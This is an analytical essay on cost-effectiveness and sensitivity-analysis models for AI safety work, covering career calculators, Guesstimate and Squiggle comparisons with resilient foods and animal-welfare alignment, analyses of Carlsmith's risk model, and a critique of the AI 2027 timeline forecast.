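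No error in these inputs could change the sign, not even an error of a factor of 33 in the most important one. A very sceptical user could combine a 0.38% chance of catastrophe with a *k* of 1% and a *c* of 3%, and the career would still equal donations of about $52,000 a year. Hazem's list of beliefs that might lead someone to reject AI safety includes low risk, useless research and being easy to replace, but not harmful research. The calculator therefore doesn't give a minimum value for a safety career, since the worst outcome is that the career makes catastrophe more likely.

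### The sign as the hard part

Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism, called the possibility of net harm the biggest thing missing from Hazem's model. He believed that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to sell, and that researchers should have done more theoretical work with no direct commercial use. He was less sure that research on current systems also crowds out more important long-term work.

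Yudkowsky's broader objection was about the sign of the impact. He thought it obvious that working on AI would outweigh everything else a person does, so he didn't object to a large number, but he called making it positive "the hard part". He said that worthless work takes up attention and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

When a reader of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* asked about research that mainly makes products safer, the author similarly conceded that they expected some people's work to be net negative, but said that everyone seemed to disagree about whose. The author suggested that a reader who thinks only 200 of the roughly 2,000 researchers do anything worthwhile should adjust the estimate. This would multiply the estimated value of each of the 200 by ten, but would still count any harm done by the others as zero.

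Hazem had not considered net harm before and proposed a fix. The model could assume a 90% chance that safety research lowers the risk by 10% per doubling, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10% per doubling. If *p* is the chance of helping, *b* the size of the benefit and *h* the size of the harm, the average is zero when

$$p\,b=(1-p)\,h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{h}{b}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

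With *p* at 90%, the harm has to be nine times the benefit. On Hazem's numbers, each doubling of research would have to raise the risk by 90%.

In Hazem's version the average effect is a cut of 8% per doubling, compared with 5% in the original calculator, so adding the possibility of harm with these numbers would raise the result to about $8.2 million a year. If the user keeps 5% for both the benefit and the harm, the result falls to $4.1 million. The harm term doesn't come close to changing the sign in either case.

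The fix also misses part of Dickens's objection because it treats safety research as either helpful or harmful, whereas he described research that may teach people something about safety and speed up AI at the same time. Whether the net effect is good depends on the sizes of the two effects, which vary from case to case, and a single probability with a fixed size of harm can't represent that variation. In the two-term model, benefit exceeds harm in 59% of draws, but the average is negative because the losses in the other draws are larger.

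### A theory of past harm

Hazem asked Dickens whether the fix was too crude. Dickens wasn't sure, and said that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why safety work has been harmful and a plan to avoid repeating that harm. He thought building that theory was more important than adjusting a model's inputs. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed Hazem to the backfire defaults in Rethink Priorities' model, but agreed that resolving the uncertainty about the sign mattered more than the numbers.

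A theory of how research causes harm can be used to distinguish one project from another, but an average chance of harm can't. Suppose that safety research has a 10% chance of harm overall, and that the harm is five times as large as the benefit. If the benefit is 1, the average effect is a gain of 0.4. Suppose also that all the harmful work is in the half of the field that makes products easier to sell. Research in that half has a 20% chance of harm and an average loss of 0.2, while research in the other half has an average gain of 1. A student who enters the overall average in the calculator gets a positive answer for both halves, even though the first half has a negative average effect.

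But there are several theories of how safety research does harm, and they count against different kinds of work. *When is AI Safety Research Harmful?* attributes the harm to the release of dangerous systems, and adds a threshold to the earlier example of a company deciding whether to release one. Developers accept more risk than they should, up to a limit, so research that brings the risk just below that limit can do harm by leading them to release a system that is still too dangerous. On this theory, even research with no commercial purpose does harm if it succeeds only partly. Yudkowsky's concern about wasted attention counts against theoretical work that leads nowhere, as the kind of work Dickens prefers often does.

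Dickens's test also assumes that at least some past safety work did harm. Someone who agrees with Christiano that the speed-up was a matter of days may have no large harm to explain. People who accept the same theory can still disagree about the size of the harm. Habryka and Christiano both accepted that RLHF had helped turn language models into products, but their estimates of the time lost differed severalfold.

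A student could use the theory to choose among projects, then use a harm term to check whether the chosen project is still worthwhile. If the student's theory is about products, the harm term requires an estimate of how much sooner the work would make a system ready to sell. Hazem's spreadsheet has no input for that estimate.

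## Guesstimate and Squiggle models that rank AI safety against other work

A donor with a fixed budget may only want to know which of two options does more good per dollar. Some Guesstimate and Squiggle models compare the options by dividing the value of one by the value of the other. If both values are positive, a bad input can at worst reverse the ranking.

### The Oxford Prioritisation Project

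The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a volunteer research group that spent January to May 2017 deciding where to donate £10,000. Its leaders, Sittler and Jacob L, reported in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that they chose the shortlist partly on hunches and that four of the group's nine members dropped out. The group built four quantitative models in its last few weeks. The leaders considered these models the project's main intellectual contribution, but also "extremely speculative".

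One model estimated the value of a donation to MIRI. It multiplied the value of the long-term future by the chance that AI causes extinction, by the share of that risk that one more researcher removes, and by the number of researchers that a dollar pays for. It measured value in HEWALYs, each roughly a year of human life adjusted for well-being. According to a comment on *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a MIRI researcher's whole career cost $1 million to $3 million, with a mean of $1.8 million.

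With these inputs, the mean estimate for a $10,000 donation to MIRI was about 2.05 billion HEWALYs. The group then combined each estimate with a prior, a distribution for how much good it expected donations to do before looking at any particular organisation. *Expected value estimates we cautiously took literally* reports that this reduced MIRI's mean by a factor of about 11 million, to 181 HEWALYs. 80,000 Hours had a mean of about 1,038 and received the money.

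A prior pulls down the most uncertain estimates furthest. Suppose the prior is lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of τ, and a project's estimate is lognormal with a median of *m* and a σ of *s*. The median after combining them is

$$m^{\,\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)}.$$

If one project has an *m* of 1,000 and an *s* of 3, and another has an *m* of 100 and an *s* of 1, their medians are 2 and 10 when τ is 1. When τ is 5, the medians are 161 and 84, which reverses the ranking. In the Oxford model, raising the prior's scale parameter above about 1.09 put MIRI ahead of 80,000 Hours.

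A reader of *Four quantitative models, aggregation and final decision* objected that learning how large the future might be should greatly raise estimates of what a donation can achieve, but this prior cancelled nearly all of the increase. The objection has merit because the width of the prior represents how much better the best donations are than typical ones, and anyone who counts future generations should expect that gap to be very large. One suggestion in *Expected value estimates we cautiously took literally* was to find which prior would have best predicted earlier years' impact. That could work for a charity with visible results, but nobody can observe how much existential risk MIRI has removed.

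### A tenfold gap in the value of AI safety

A separate estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum put the cost-effectiveness of AI safety at about ten times the Oxford model's figure. A commenter attributed the difference to the estimate's assumption that a researcher-year costs $50,000, which the commenter thought was too low by around a factor of ten. Salaries are often higher, employers also pay overheads, and doubling the money doesn't double the amount of specialised research. In one survey, effective altruist organisations said they would give up around $4 million in donations to hire a senior person three years sooner.

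The estimate's author agreed that the cost should be higher, but had been happy to leave it low to compensate for a likely underestimate of impact. The calculation used the average impact of a researcher in a field of 10,000, and one more researcher in today's much smaller field probably achieves more. Correcting only the cost therefore removes one of two errors that partly offset each other. Neither error can make AI safety look harmful, but a tenfold change can easily alter its ranking against other work.

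### Food for a world without sunlight

David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption blocks the sun. He built a Guesstimate model to compare AI safety with preparing resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that digest natural gas. He adapted the Oxford model for the AI safety half.

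The first version estimated that the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods did about half as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. The peer-reviewed version, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), estimated that it did four to six times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. One reason is that the first version counted only one way a food crisis could damage the far future, a collapse of civilisation followed by a failure to recover. *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) added lasting harm to human values and a higher chance of further catastrophes.

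The 2022 paper gives these inputs for AI safety.

| Input | 90% interval | Mean | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over 100 years | 2.3% to 38% | 16% | Upper bound from the astronomer Martin Rees; the mean agrees with Ord |
| Share of that risk due to AI | 6.4% to 58% | 26% | Opinion among existential risk researchers |
| Risk from AI, estimated directly | 0.8% to 20% | 8% | An earlier paper co-written by Denkenberger |
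| Safety researchers when risky AI arrives | 90 to 1,000 | 500 | Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey's model |
| Share of AI risk averted by doubling all safety work | 0.1% to 10% | 3% | The same model |
| Researchers eventually added per recruit | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 | The same model |
| Cost of one researcher's career | $3M to $10M | $6M | The Oxford model, with a higher cost |

The model assigns two-thirds of the weight to the product of the first two rows and one-third to the direct estimate, which gives an AI risk of about 5.5%. Multiplying the means, and then multiplying by 1.4 because the first extra researchers achieve more than later ones, gives about 10 microdooms per career. This matches Jurkovic's linear estimate, although more than half of it comes from the additional people each recruit attracts.

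Denkenberger and colleagues ran the comparison with two sets of inputs for foods, one partly from a survey of global catastrophe researchers and the other from Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The ratios below are the mean cost-effectiveness of foods divided by the mean for AI safety, and the confidence is the share of draws in which foods are more cost-effective.

| Money spent on foods | Ratio, survey | Confidence, survey | Ratio, Sandberg | Confidence, Sandberg |
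|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average of the first $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The survey version has higher ratios but lower confidence because its inputs have wider ranges, which raise the mean and produce more draws in which foods rank below AI safety.

The two versions differ more than the table suggests. Survey respondents thought on average that a sudden 10% loss of world food output would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%, while Sandberg's mean was 0.03%, about 400 times lower. For a full-scale nuclear war, the figures were 42% and 7%. Sandberg's results are still close to the survey's because he also assumed that preparations would last about four times as long and cost half as much. The survey is weak evidence because only eight of the 32 people ALLFED contacted replied, four of the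 eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two co-wrote the paper.

### Which inputs drove the ranking

The result depended most on the long-term damage from a 10% food shortfall in the survey version, and on the yearly probability of nuclear war in Sandberg's version. AI safety ranked ahead of the next dollar for foods only when Denkenberger and colleagues set three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, to their pessimistic ends at the same time. They described the case for funding foods now as robust within the model's assumptions.

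This test makes the ranking look more robust than it is. Three independent inputs would all fall in their worst 5% in only one draw in 8,000, but AI safety ranks higher in 2% of the survey version's draws because many milder combinations also reverse the ranking.

The analysis also left out every AI input, on the grounds that the Oxford group had already examined them. Suppose AI risk is 10%, as Ord estimated, each doubling of safety work removes 5% of that risk, as Hazem assumed, and a researcher's career costs $1.8 million, as in the Oxford model. AI safety would then be about ten times as cost-effective. If the published ratios are right, it would be more cost-effective than the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods in both versions, but still far less so than the next dollar.

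However, the published figures are inconsistent. The 90% interval for AI safety is 0.02 to 10 microdooms per million dollars, which implies a mean of about 3 if the distribution is lognormal, and the stated inputs give a similar figure. But the ratios in the table imply a mean of 25 to 30, well above the top of the interval. If the lower mean is correct, the advantage of foods over AI safety is about ten times larger than the paper claims, and the ranking holds even after the three changes above.

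The large advantage of the next dollar comes mostly from assuming diminishing returns. If the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, a field with $1 million behind it gains 100 times as much from a dollar as it will after $100 million. The paper counts under $1 million spent on resilient foods so far, nearly all through ALLFED, but acknowledges that companies may have spent tens of millions developing some of the same foods for other reasons. Counting $30 million would reduce the ratios for the next dollar from 400 to about 13 and from 100 to about 3. The paper responds that some very cheap steps remain undone, such as planning how to tell national leaders about these foods in a crisis.

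The same group had already published a companion paper on disasters that disable electricity and industry, such as a severe solar storm. In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimated a 50% to 88% chance that spending about $40 million on preparation is more cost-effective than AI safety. They had to make four inputs pessimistic in Sandberg's version of the model, and seven in the other, for AI safety to rank higher. They still thought AI safety was more important overall and should get more money in total. Both can be true because a neglected problem can be the better use of the next dollar even if it needs a smaller total budget.

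### Aligning AI with animal welfare

The newest of these models is in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026). It compares how much good a dollar does when spent on the general problem of getting a superintelligence to pursue any chosen goal safely with how much it does when spent on making sure that the goal includes animal welfare. In September 2025, Dickens had argued that the animal problem was the better choice, because he thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an AI aligned with humans would be bad for animals, and the problem received far less than 20% as much funding as AI safety.

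In his Squiggle model, a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total cost of solving the problem it goes to. Work on the animal problem pays off only if somebody solves general alignment and the resulting AI would not have been good for animals anyway. If general alignment costs *C* and the animal problem is *F* times cheaper, a dollar makes 1/*C* of the progress needed on the first and *F*/*C* on the second. Dividing one by the other removes *C*:

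$$\text{progress ratio}=F\times M\times P\times(1-G).$$

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| *F*, how many times cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 |
| *M*, field-building multiplier (future spending that a dollar attracts) | 1 to 10 |
| *P*, probability that somebody solves alignment | 12% |
| *G*, probability that an aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| *b*, badness of a bad outcome relative to the goodness of a good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

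The cancellation is useful because Dickens put the cost of alignment anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion. But the ratio still depends on that cost through *P*, which he calculated in a separate model as the probability that total spending on alignment exceeds its cost. Someone who thinks alignment is cheaper should also raise *P*, which raises the ratio.

In the model, work on the animal problem is 1.7 times as cost-effective as general alignment work at making progress, with a 90% interval of 0.22 to 5.1. To compare the effects on animals alone, the model also counts the chance that an aligned AI turns out well for animals as a benefit of general alignment work. Work on the animal problem is then 2.7 times as cost-effective, with an interval of 0.34 to 7.9. This second ratio excludes alignment's effects on humans.

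A formula that reproduces the second result is

$$\text{animal welfare ratio}=\frac{F\,M\,P\,(1-G)(1+b)}{G-(1-G)\,b}.$$

The next table uses both formulas, with the average values of *F*, *M* and *b*, to show how a few changes affect the ranking.

| Inputs | Progress ratio | Animal welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| *M* fixed at 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| *M* fixed at 1, *P* raised to 20% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
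| *G* raised to 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| *P* and *G* both 50% | 12 | 27 |

Dickens himself reported the reversal in the second row. If work on the animal problem attracts no further spending, general alignment is 1.5 times as cost-effective for animals. The ranking changes when the multiplier for further spending is about 1.5, near the bottom of his range. He chose that range by intuition, and thought it plausible that attracting further spending has almost no effect or that it accounts for almost all the benefit.

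The multiplier matters so much because it is the only part of the model that accounts for neglectedness. Dickens's 2025 argument assumed, as Denkenberger's model does, that cost-effectiveness falls as a problem receives more money. In the Squiggle model, cost-effectiveness depends on the total cost of the solution, so the lack of funding for the animal problem no longer counts directly in its favour. Dickens had tried to model the chance that an extra dollar turns failure into success, but the mathematics became "weird", so he gave every dollar equal credit. The error this introduces cancels in the ratio only if the next dollar differs from the average dollar by the same factor in both fields, which is unlikely when one has received billions and the other almost nothing.

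One commenter disputed this structure, arguing that aligning AI with all sentient beings might be simpler than aligning it with humans alone, and that humans would benefit automatically. Dickens replied that nearly all alignment research is about how to give an AI any goal at all, and that once that problem is solved, choosing a goal that includes animals is technically easy, though socially difficult. If the commenter is right, work on the animal problem could succeed before general alignment is solved, and the model should not multiply by *P*. Removing *P* raises the progress ratio about eightfold.

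### Inputs that match an intuition

Dickens wrote an outline, had Squiggle AI turn it into code, and then corrected and improved the code by hand. He chose all the parameter values himself. The results matched what he would have guessed without a model: working on the animal problem was a better way to help animals, but not by a huge margin. He didn't consciously adjust the inputs to get this answer, but admitted he might have done so subconsciously.

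The match therefore doesn't independently support his guess, since both came from his own intuitions. He did leave at least one input alone, keeping the separate model's 12% chance of solving alignment although he would have put it at perhaps 20%. With 20%, the animal problem would have stayed slightly ahead for animals even without any field-building effect, as the third row of the table shows. His best-known sensitivity result thus depends on which of these two estimates he uses.

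Dickens also warned that the model treats inputs as independent when some of them follow from the same beliefs. He doubts that the main current approaches to alignment will work or that they would be good for animals by default. He therefore chose a low *P* and a high *G*, presumably because an approach that did work would have to generalise human values more broadly. Someone with more faith in current methods might raise *P* and lower *G* together. Both changes favour the animal problem, and setting both inputs to 50% multiplies its advantage for animals by ten. Varying one input at a time would understate the effect of this disagreement.

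Dickens inferred from the close result that campaigning for a pause in AI development was better than work on the animal problem. He already preferred a pause campaign to alignment research, and the model gave no strong reason to prefer the animal problem to alignment research. But the model ranks the animal problem somewhat higher than alignment research, so his conclusion holds only if a pause campaign beats alignment research by more than that margin.

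### What a ratio hides

The mean of a ratio can favour whichever option is in the numerator. In Dickens's progress comparison, the median ratio is only about 1.1, and the animal problem comes out ahead in about 53% of draws. If the ratio is inverted, the same inputs make general alignment about 1.5 times as cost-effective as the animal problem on average. Dickens's choice of numerator is correct for expected value if *F* and *M* are independent of the cost of general alignment, as he assumed. If *F* is independent of the cost of the animal problem instead, the ratio of expected progress falls from 1.8 to 1.1.

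A ratio can also hide a change of sign. Once *b*, the badness of a bad outcome for animals, exceeds *G*/(1 − *G*), or 2.3 with Dickens's inputs, solving general alignment does animals more harm than good on average. The ratio is enormous just below that value and negative just above it. Dickens called *b* his biggest uncertainty and thought that a value of 100 or more would be reasonable if a bad future means wild animals suffering across the universe. He expected such a value to make the animal problem look much better, but at a *b* of 100 the ratio is about −6, which no longer describes how many times better one option is than the other.

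If both options are net harmful, the ratio is positive again and hides the harm. Denkenberger and colleagues set net harm aside because it could affect both foods and AI safety and "there is no obvious reason why either would be more affected". Harm that is proportional to benefit leaves the ratio unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking. If each option's harm is 177% of its benefit, as in the worked two-term model, a ratio of 6 in favour of foods stays at 6, but foods now do six times as much net damage per dollar. AI safety is then the less harmful choice, and giving to neither is better than giving to either.

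Their model doesn't treat the two options equally. It reduces the benefit from foods to account for moral hazard, the possibility that countries keep larger nuclear arsenals once they know that a food backup exists. The paper estimates the size of this effect from the Cold War, when predictions of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold and arsenals then shrank by about 20%, which cut the potential damage by perhaps 10%. That suggests a loss of about 1% of the benefit from foods. The two versions of the model use mean losses of 4% and 0.4%.

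The AI half has no matching deduction for bringing AI sooner. It can produce a negative value only because a normal distribution with the stated interval for the number of researchers falls below zero in about 2% of draws, unless the software discards them. If each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, bringing advanced AI forward by just under nine hours cancels the 10 microdooms that a researcher's career removes. If hiring that researcher brings advanced AI forward by more than that, the donation to AI safety raises the risk of catastrophe, even if the model ranks the donation above the alternative.

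## What sensitivity analysis shows

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects a model's result. It can show which disagreements are worth settling and how large an error would change the conclusion. The two-term model, which weighs researchers gained against time lost, is simple enough to analyse with formulas instead of random draws. The results for it below are original calculations.

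### One input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input from the low end of its range to the high end while holding the others at fixed values, which the analyst has to choose. The table shows the programme's net effect, in percentage points of risk removed, as each input moves from its 5th percentile to its 95th.

| Input moved | Others at their medians | Others at their means |
|---|---|---|
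| Researcher productivity, 0.3 to 3 microdooms | −0.17 to +1.18 | −0.93 to +0.42 |
| Time lost, 0.1 to 1 year | +0.37 to −0.53 | +0.34 to −2.06 |
| Risk per year lost, 0.1% to 10% | +0.44 to −2.69 | +0.57 to −3.43 |

Every input can change the sign by itself, and risk per year lost has the widest effect in both columns. Productivity has the second-widest effect when the other inputs are at their medians, but time lost does when they are at their means. The order changes because time lost is multiplied by risk per year lost, which is 1% at the median and 2.66% at the mean.

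The chance that each input lies on the favourable side of the break-even value calculated earlier is 12% for productivity (above 2.15 microdooms), 32% for time lost (below 12 weeks) and 61% for risk per year lost (below 1.5%). Risk per year lost is therefore probably low enough for the programme to do good, although the expected effect is a loss.

Break-even values calculated one input at a time also make the result look more robust than it is. A single input has to change by a factor of about 1.8 to reverse the sign, but a 21% change in each of the three means is enough if they all move in the programme's favour.

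### Correlations and shares of variance

Guesstimate's sensitivity view plots an input's sampled values against those of the result and reports their correlation. In the two-term model, the correlation with the net effect is 0.14 for productivity, −0.24 for time lost and −0.75 for risk per year lost. The squares of these correlations, 2%, 6% and 57%, are the shares of the result's variance that a straight-line fit to each input explains. They add up to only 64%. Time lost and risk per year lost are multiplied together in the model, and a plot of a single input cannot show their combined effect.

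Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, can measure this. For a result *Y* and an input *X*<sub>*i*</sub>, the first-order index and the total index are

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y\mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},\qquad S_{Ti}=\frac{E\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\text{all other inputs})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance in the model's output that would disappear, on average, if someone learned only that input's value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the values of all the other inputs.

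A lognormal's variance is its squared mean times e<sup>σ²</sup> − 1. That last factor is 0.63 for productivity and time lost, and 6.09 for risk per year lost. The variance of the benefit is therefore 0.606² × 0.63, or 0.23. The variance of the harm is

$$1.076^2\times(0.63+6.09+0.63\times6.09)=0.73+7.06+4.46.$$

The three terms correspond to time lost, risk per year lost and the interaction between them. Dividing each term by the total variance of 12.5 gives the sensitivity indices for the net effect.

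The analyst can also ask what determines the ratio of benefit to harm, whose logarithm is

$$\ln\frac{B}{H}=\ln N+\ln p-\ln T-\ln r.$$

Here the inputs add instead of multiplying, so they don't interact and their variances sum. A hundredfold range has twice the σ of a tenfold range, so the three variances are in the ratio 1:1:4, and risk per year lost accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

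| Input | Log ratio | Net effect, first-order | Net effect, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher productivity | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| Time lost | 17% | 6% | 42% |
| Risk per year lost | 67% | 57% | 92% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because it counts the interaction twice.

Productivity supplies a sixth of the variance in the log ratio column and almost none in the others. The log ratio's indices show which inputs determine whether benefit exceeds harm, and by that measure productivity matters as much as time lost. The variance of the net effect comes mostly from a few draws with enormous losses, which productivity does little to offset. Those draws also make the net effect's indices, unlike the log ratio's, hard to estimate by sampling. In a run of 5,000 draws, the standard error of the harm's variance is about twice the variance itself.

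### The value of better information

Variance measures uncertainty, but a funder only needs to reduce uncertainty that could change a decision. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when the funder learns something before deciding.

Suppose the alternative to the programme is to do nothing. A funder who learns nothing more rejects the programme, because it has an expected loss of 0.47 points, and ends up with zero. A funder who could see the true value of every input would run the programme exactly when benefit exceeds harm. For two independent lognormals, the average result is

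$$E[\max(B-H,0)]=\bar B\,\Phi(d)-\bar H\,\Phi(d-\sigma),\qquad d=\frac{\ln(\bar B/\bar H)}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the bars mark means, and σ is 1.71, the standard deviation of the log ratio. This gives *d* = 0.52, Φ(*d*) = 0.70 and Φ(*d* − σ) = 0.12. The fully informed funder keeps 70% of the average benefit and suffers only 12% of the average harm:

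$$0.606\times0.70-1.076\times0.12\approx0.30.$$

Perfect information is worth about 0.30 percentage points of risk, or 3,000 microdooms. That equals the risk reduction from about 2,500 researcher-years of safety work at mean productivity.

The same method gives the value of learning a single input. A funder who learns only risk per year lost runs the programme if that risk is below 1.5%, which improves the expected outcome by 0.23 points. Learning only time lost or only productivity improves it by 0.06 points in each case. The three values add up to more than 0.30 because learning either of two inputs can prevent the same mistake.

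Learning more about time lost is worth as much to the funder as learning more about productivity, although time lost accounts for far more of the variance in the net effect. Most of that variance is in how large the losses are, and the funder avoids all of those losses by declining to fund the work.

A real study would leave some uncertainty. If it halved the variance of the logarithm of risk per year lost, it would narrow the range for that input from a hundredfold to about 26-fold and be worth 0.13 points. The value also depends on the funder's prior beliefs. With the lower range for risk per year lost (0.01% to 1%), which gives an expected gain, even perfect information is worth only 0.03 points, because the funder would fund the work anyway and would seldom regret it much.

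### When the inputs are correlated

All these results assume independent inputs, but a person who expects AI to be very dangerous may reasonably expect both a high risk per year lost and a large benefit from each researcher. Suppose the logarithms of those two inputs have a correlation of 0.5.

The correlation between the logarithm of productivity and the log ratio then falls from 0.41 to exactly zero. Higher productivity still raises the benefit, but it now tends to come with a higher risk per year lost, and the two effects cancel. An analyst who relied on the scatter plot would wrongly conclude that productivity doesn't matter. Changing one input at a time overstates the effect of productivity. It still shows the full swing from −0.17 to +1.18 points, as though someone could become more optimistic about research without changing any other belief.

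Sobol indices also become harder to interpret. The first-order indices for the log ratio are now zero for productivity, 25% for time lost and 56% for risk per year lost. The remaining 19% is the total index for productivity, which is the share of variance left when the other two inputs are known. Correlation can make an input's total index smaller than its first-order index, which cannot happen with independent inputs, so the difference between the two no longer measures interaction.

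The break-even value for risk per year lost moves only from 1.5% to 1.6% when the calculation allows for what a higher risk implies about productivity. Value of information changes more. Learning productivity alone is now worth nothing instead of 0.06 points, because expected harm is 1.78 times expected benefit whatever productivity turns out to be. Value of information handles correlation correctly only if the analyst has included it in the model. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence might pay for a study of researcher productivity that could not change the decision.

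### Spreading uncertainty over Carlsmith's model

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities. These are the probabilities that people can build the relevant systems, that they have strong incentives to, that alignment is hard, that misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways, that this power-seeking scales up until humanity loses control, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. He first arrived at about 5% and later raised this to about 10%.

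Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) analyzed a version of this model using the method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the Drake equation. Froolow, a health economist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. Each of the 5,000 simulations picked one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiplied the answers together.

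Multiplying the survey's central answers gives an 18.7% risk that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. But about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. A single low probability makes the whole product small, because none of the others can exceed 100%. Froolow led with the geometric mean, which was 1.6%.

That figure is misleading as an estimate of the risk. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other with a 20% chance. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 1.6%, but a person who doesn't know which world this is faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. In Froolow's simulations, modeling the uncertainty changed how risk appeared to be distributed over possible worlds, but the ordinary mean, which gives the overall probability, stayed close to the original estimate.

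A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, while noting exceptions and objections from Toby Ord. That defence applies to several people's estimates of one probability, and is weaker for simulated worlds because each of them might be the real one.

Mixing answers from different respondents also removes any correlation among each respondent's answers. Suppose one person answers 90% to all six questions and another answers 30%. Multiplying each person's own answers together and averaging the two products gives 27%, but mixing their answers at random gives an average of 4.7%. Froolow's respondents evidently differed less consistently than these two people, or the ordinary mean would have fallen further.

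The study is more useful as a guide to research. Froolow found that the best way to distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones was to learn whether people could contain a misaligned AI before it disempowered humanity. This was also the only question on which experts and non-experts clearly disagreed. Non-experts put the chance of stopping the AI at about one in two, and experts put it at about one in four.

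### Adding dates

In a second study, Froolow changed the model's structure to include time. Carlsmith's model calculates whether AI clears a series of hurdles, but not when. In Froolow's version, an AI catastrophe, a full solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe each take some number of years, and whichever comes first prevents the others.

The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always be solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected it to be solved first. When Froolow drew the dates at random from the survey, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. He fixed the probability of each step at its mean, so only adding the dates could have caused the change.

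Varying Carlsmith's six probabilities would not have revealed this. An analyst could reach 6.7% by lowering one of them, but the original model gives no reason to do so, because it has no variable for the date of a solution. A Sobol analysis would have divided all of the variance in the model among the six probabilities and none to the missing dates, even though that variance can reflect only a small part of the analyst's uncertainty.

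Higher risks of nuclear war or lasting totalitarian rule offset some of the fall in AI risk, so total risk fell by less than the headline result suggests. Froolow also treated alignment as a single event that completely ends the danger from AI, and assumed that time, rather than money or talent, limits progress. He did not claim that his model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

Other structural changes raise the estimate. Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith's model allows catastrophe only if six things all go wrong. If each has an 80% chance of going wrong, the risk is 26%. If humanity instead survives only when six things all go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 74%.

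In Froolow's race model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, and each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. He had little confidence in that figure. If it is right, lost time in the two-term model lowers the chance of a good outcome by only 0.04 points, and the programme has an expected gain of 0.57 points.

An analyst can include a structural doubt in a sensitivity analysis by making it an input. If there is a 50% chance that the programme has no effect on when AI arrives, because someone else would have caused the same speed-up, the mean harm halves and the expected effect becomes a gain of 0.07 points. Learning whether the harm exists would be worth 0.24 points, about the same as learning the exact risk per year lost in the original model. But this works only for doubts that someone has thought of. In a model with no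 harm term, productivity accounts for all of the variance, and even perfect information has no value to a funder choosing between the programme and nothing, because funding the programme is always the better choice in that model.

### A forecast that barely depended on its starting point

Models of safety impact often take the arrival date of advanced AI from someone else's forecast. One of the best-known forecasts accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that includes the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The forecast uses a simulation to predict when an AI will be a superhuman coder, able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The simulation extrapolates AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

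The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). About 40% of the forecast's probability went to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}<\frac{T_0}{\alpha}.$$

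With median inputs of 4.5 months and 10%, the total cannot exceed 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite by then, however short it was at the start.

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The forecast still peaked in mid-2026 and had a median of 2035. On the median curve, going from 15 minutes to a threshold of six working weeks takes about ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only 15 months. At a constant doubling time, those doublings would add more than 13 years.

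A conventional sensitivity analysis would not have found the problem, because the simulation held the starting horizon and the 10% fixed. A fixed input accounts for none of the output variance, however important it is. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, says its author had earlier found the curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but had not noticed how strange it was. The nanosecond test worked because it used an absurd value, for which everyone knew roughly what the answer should be.

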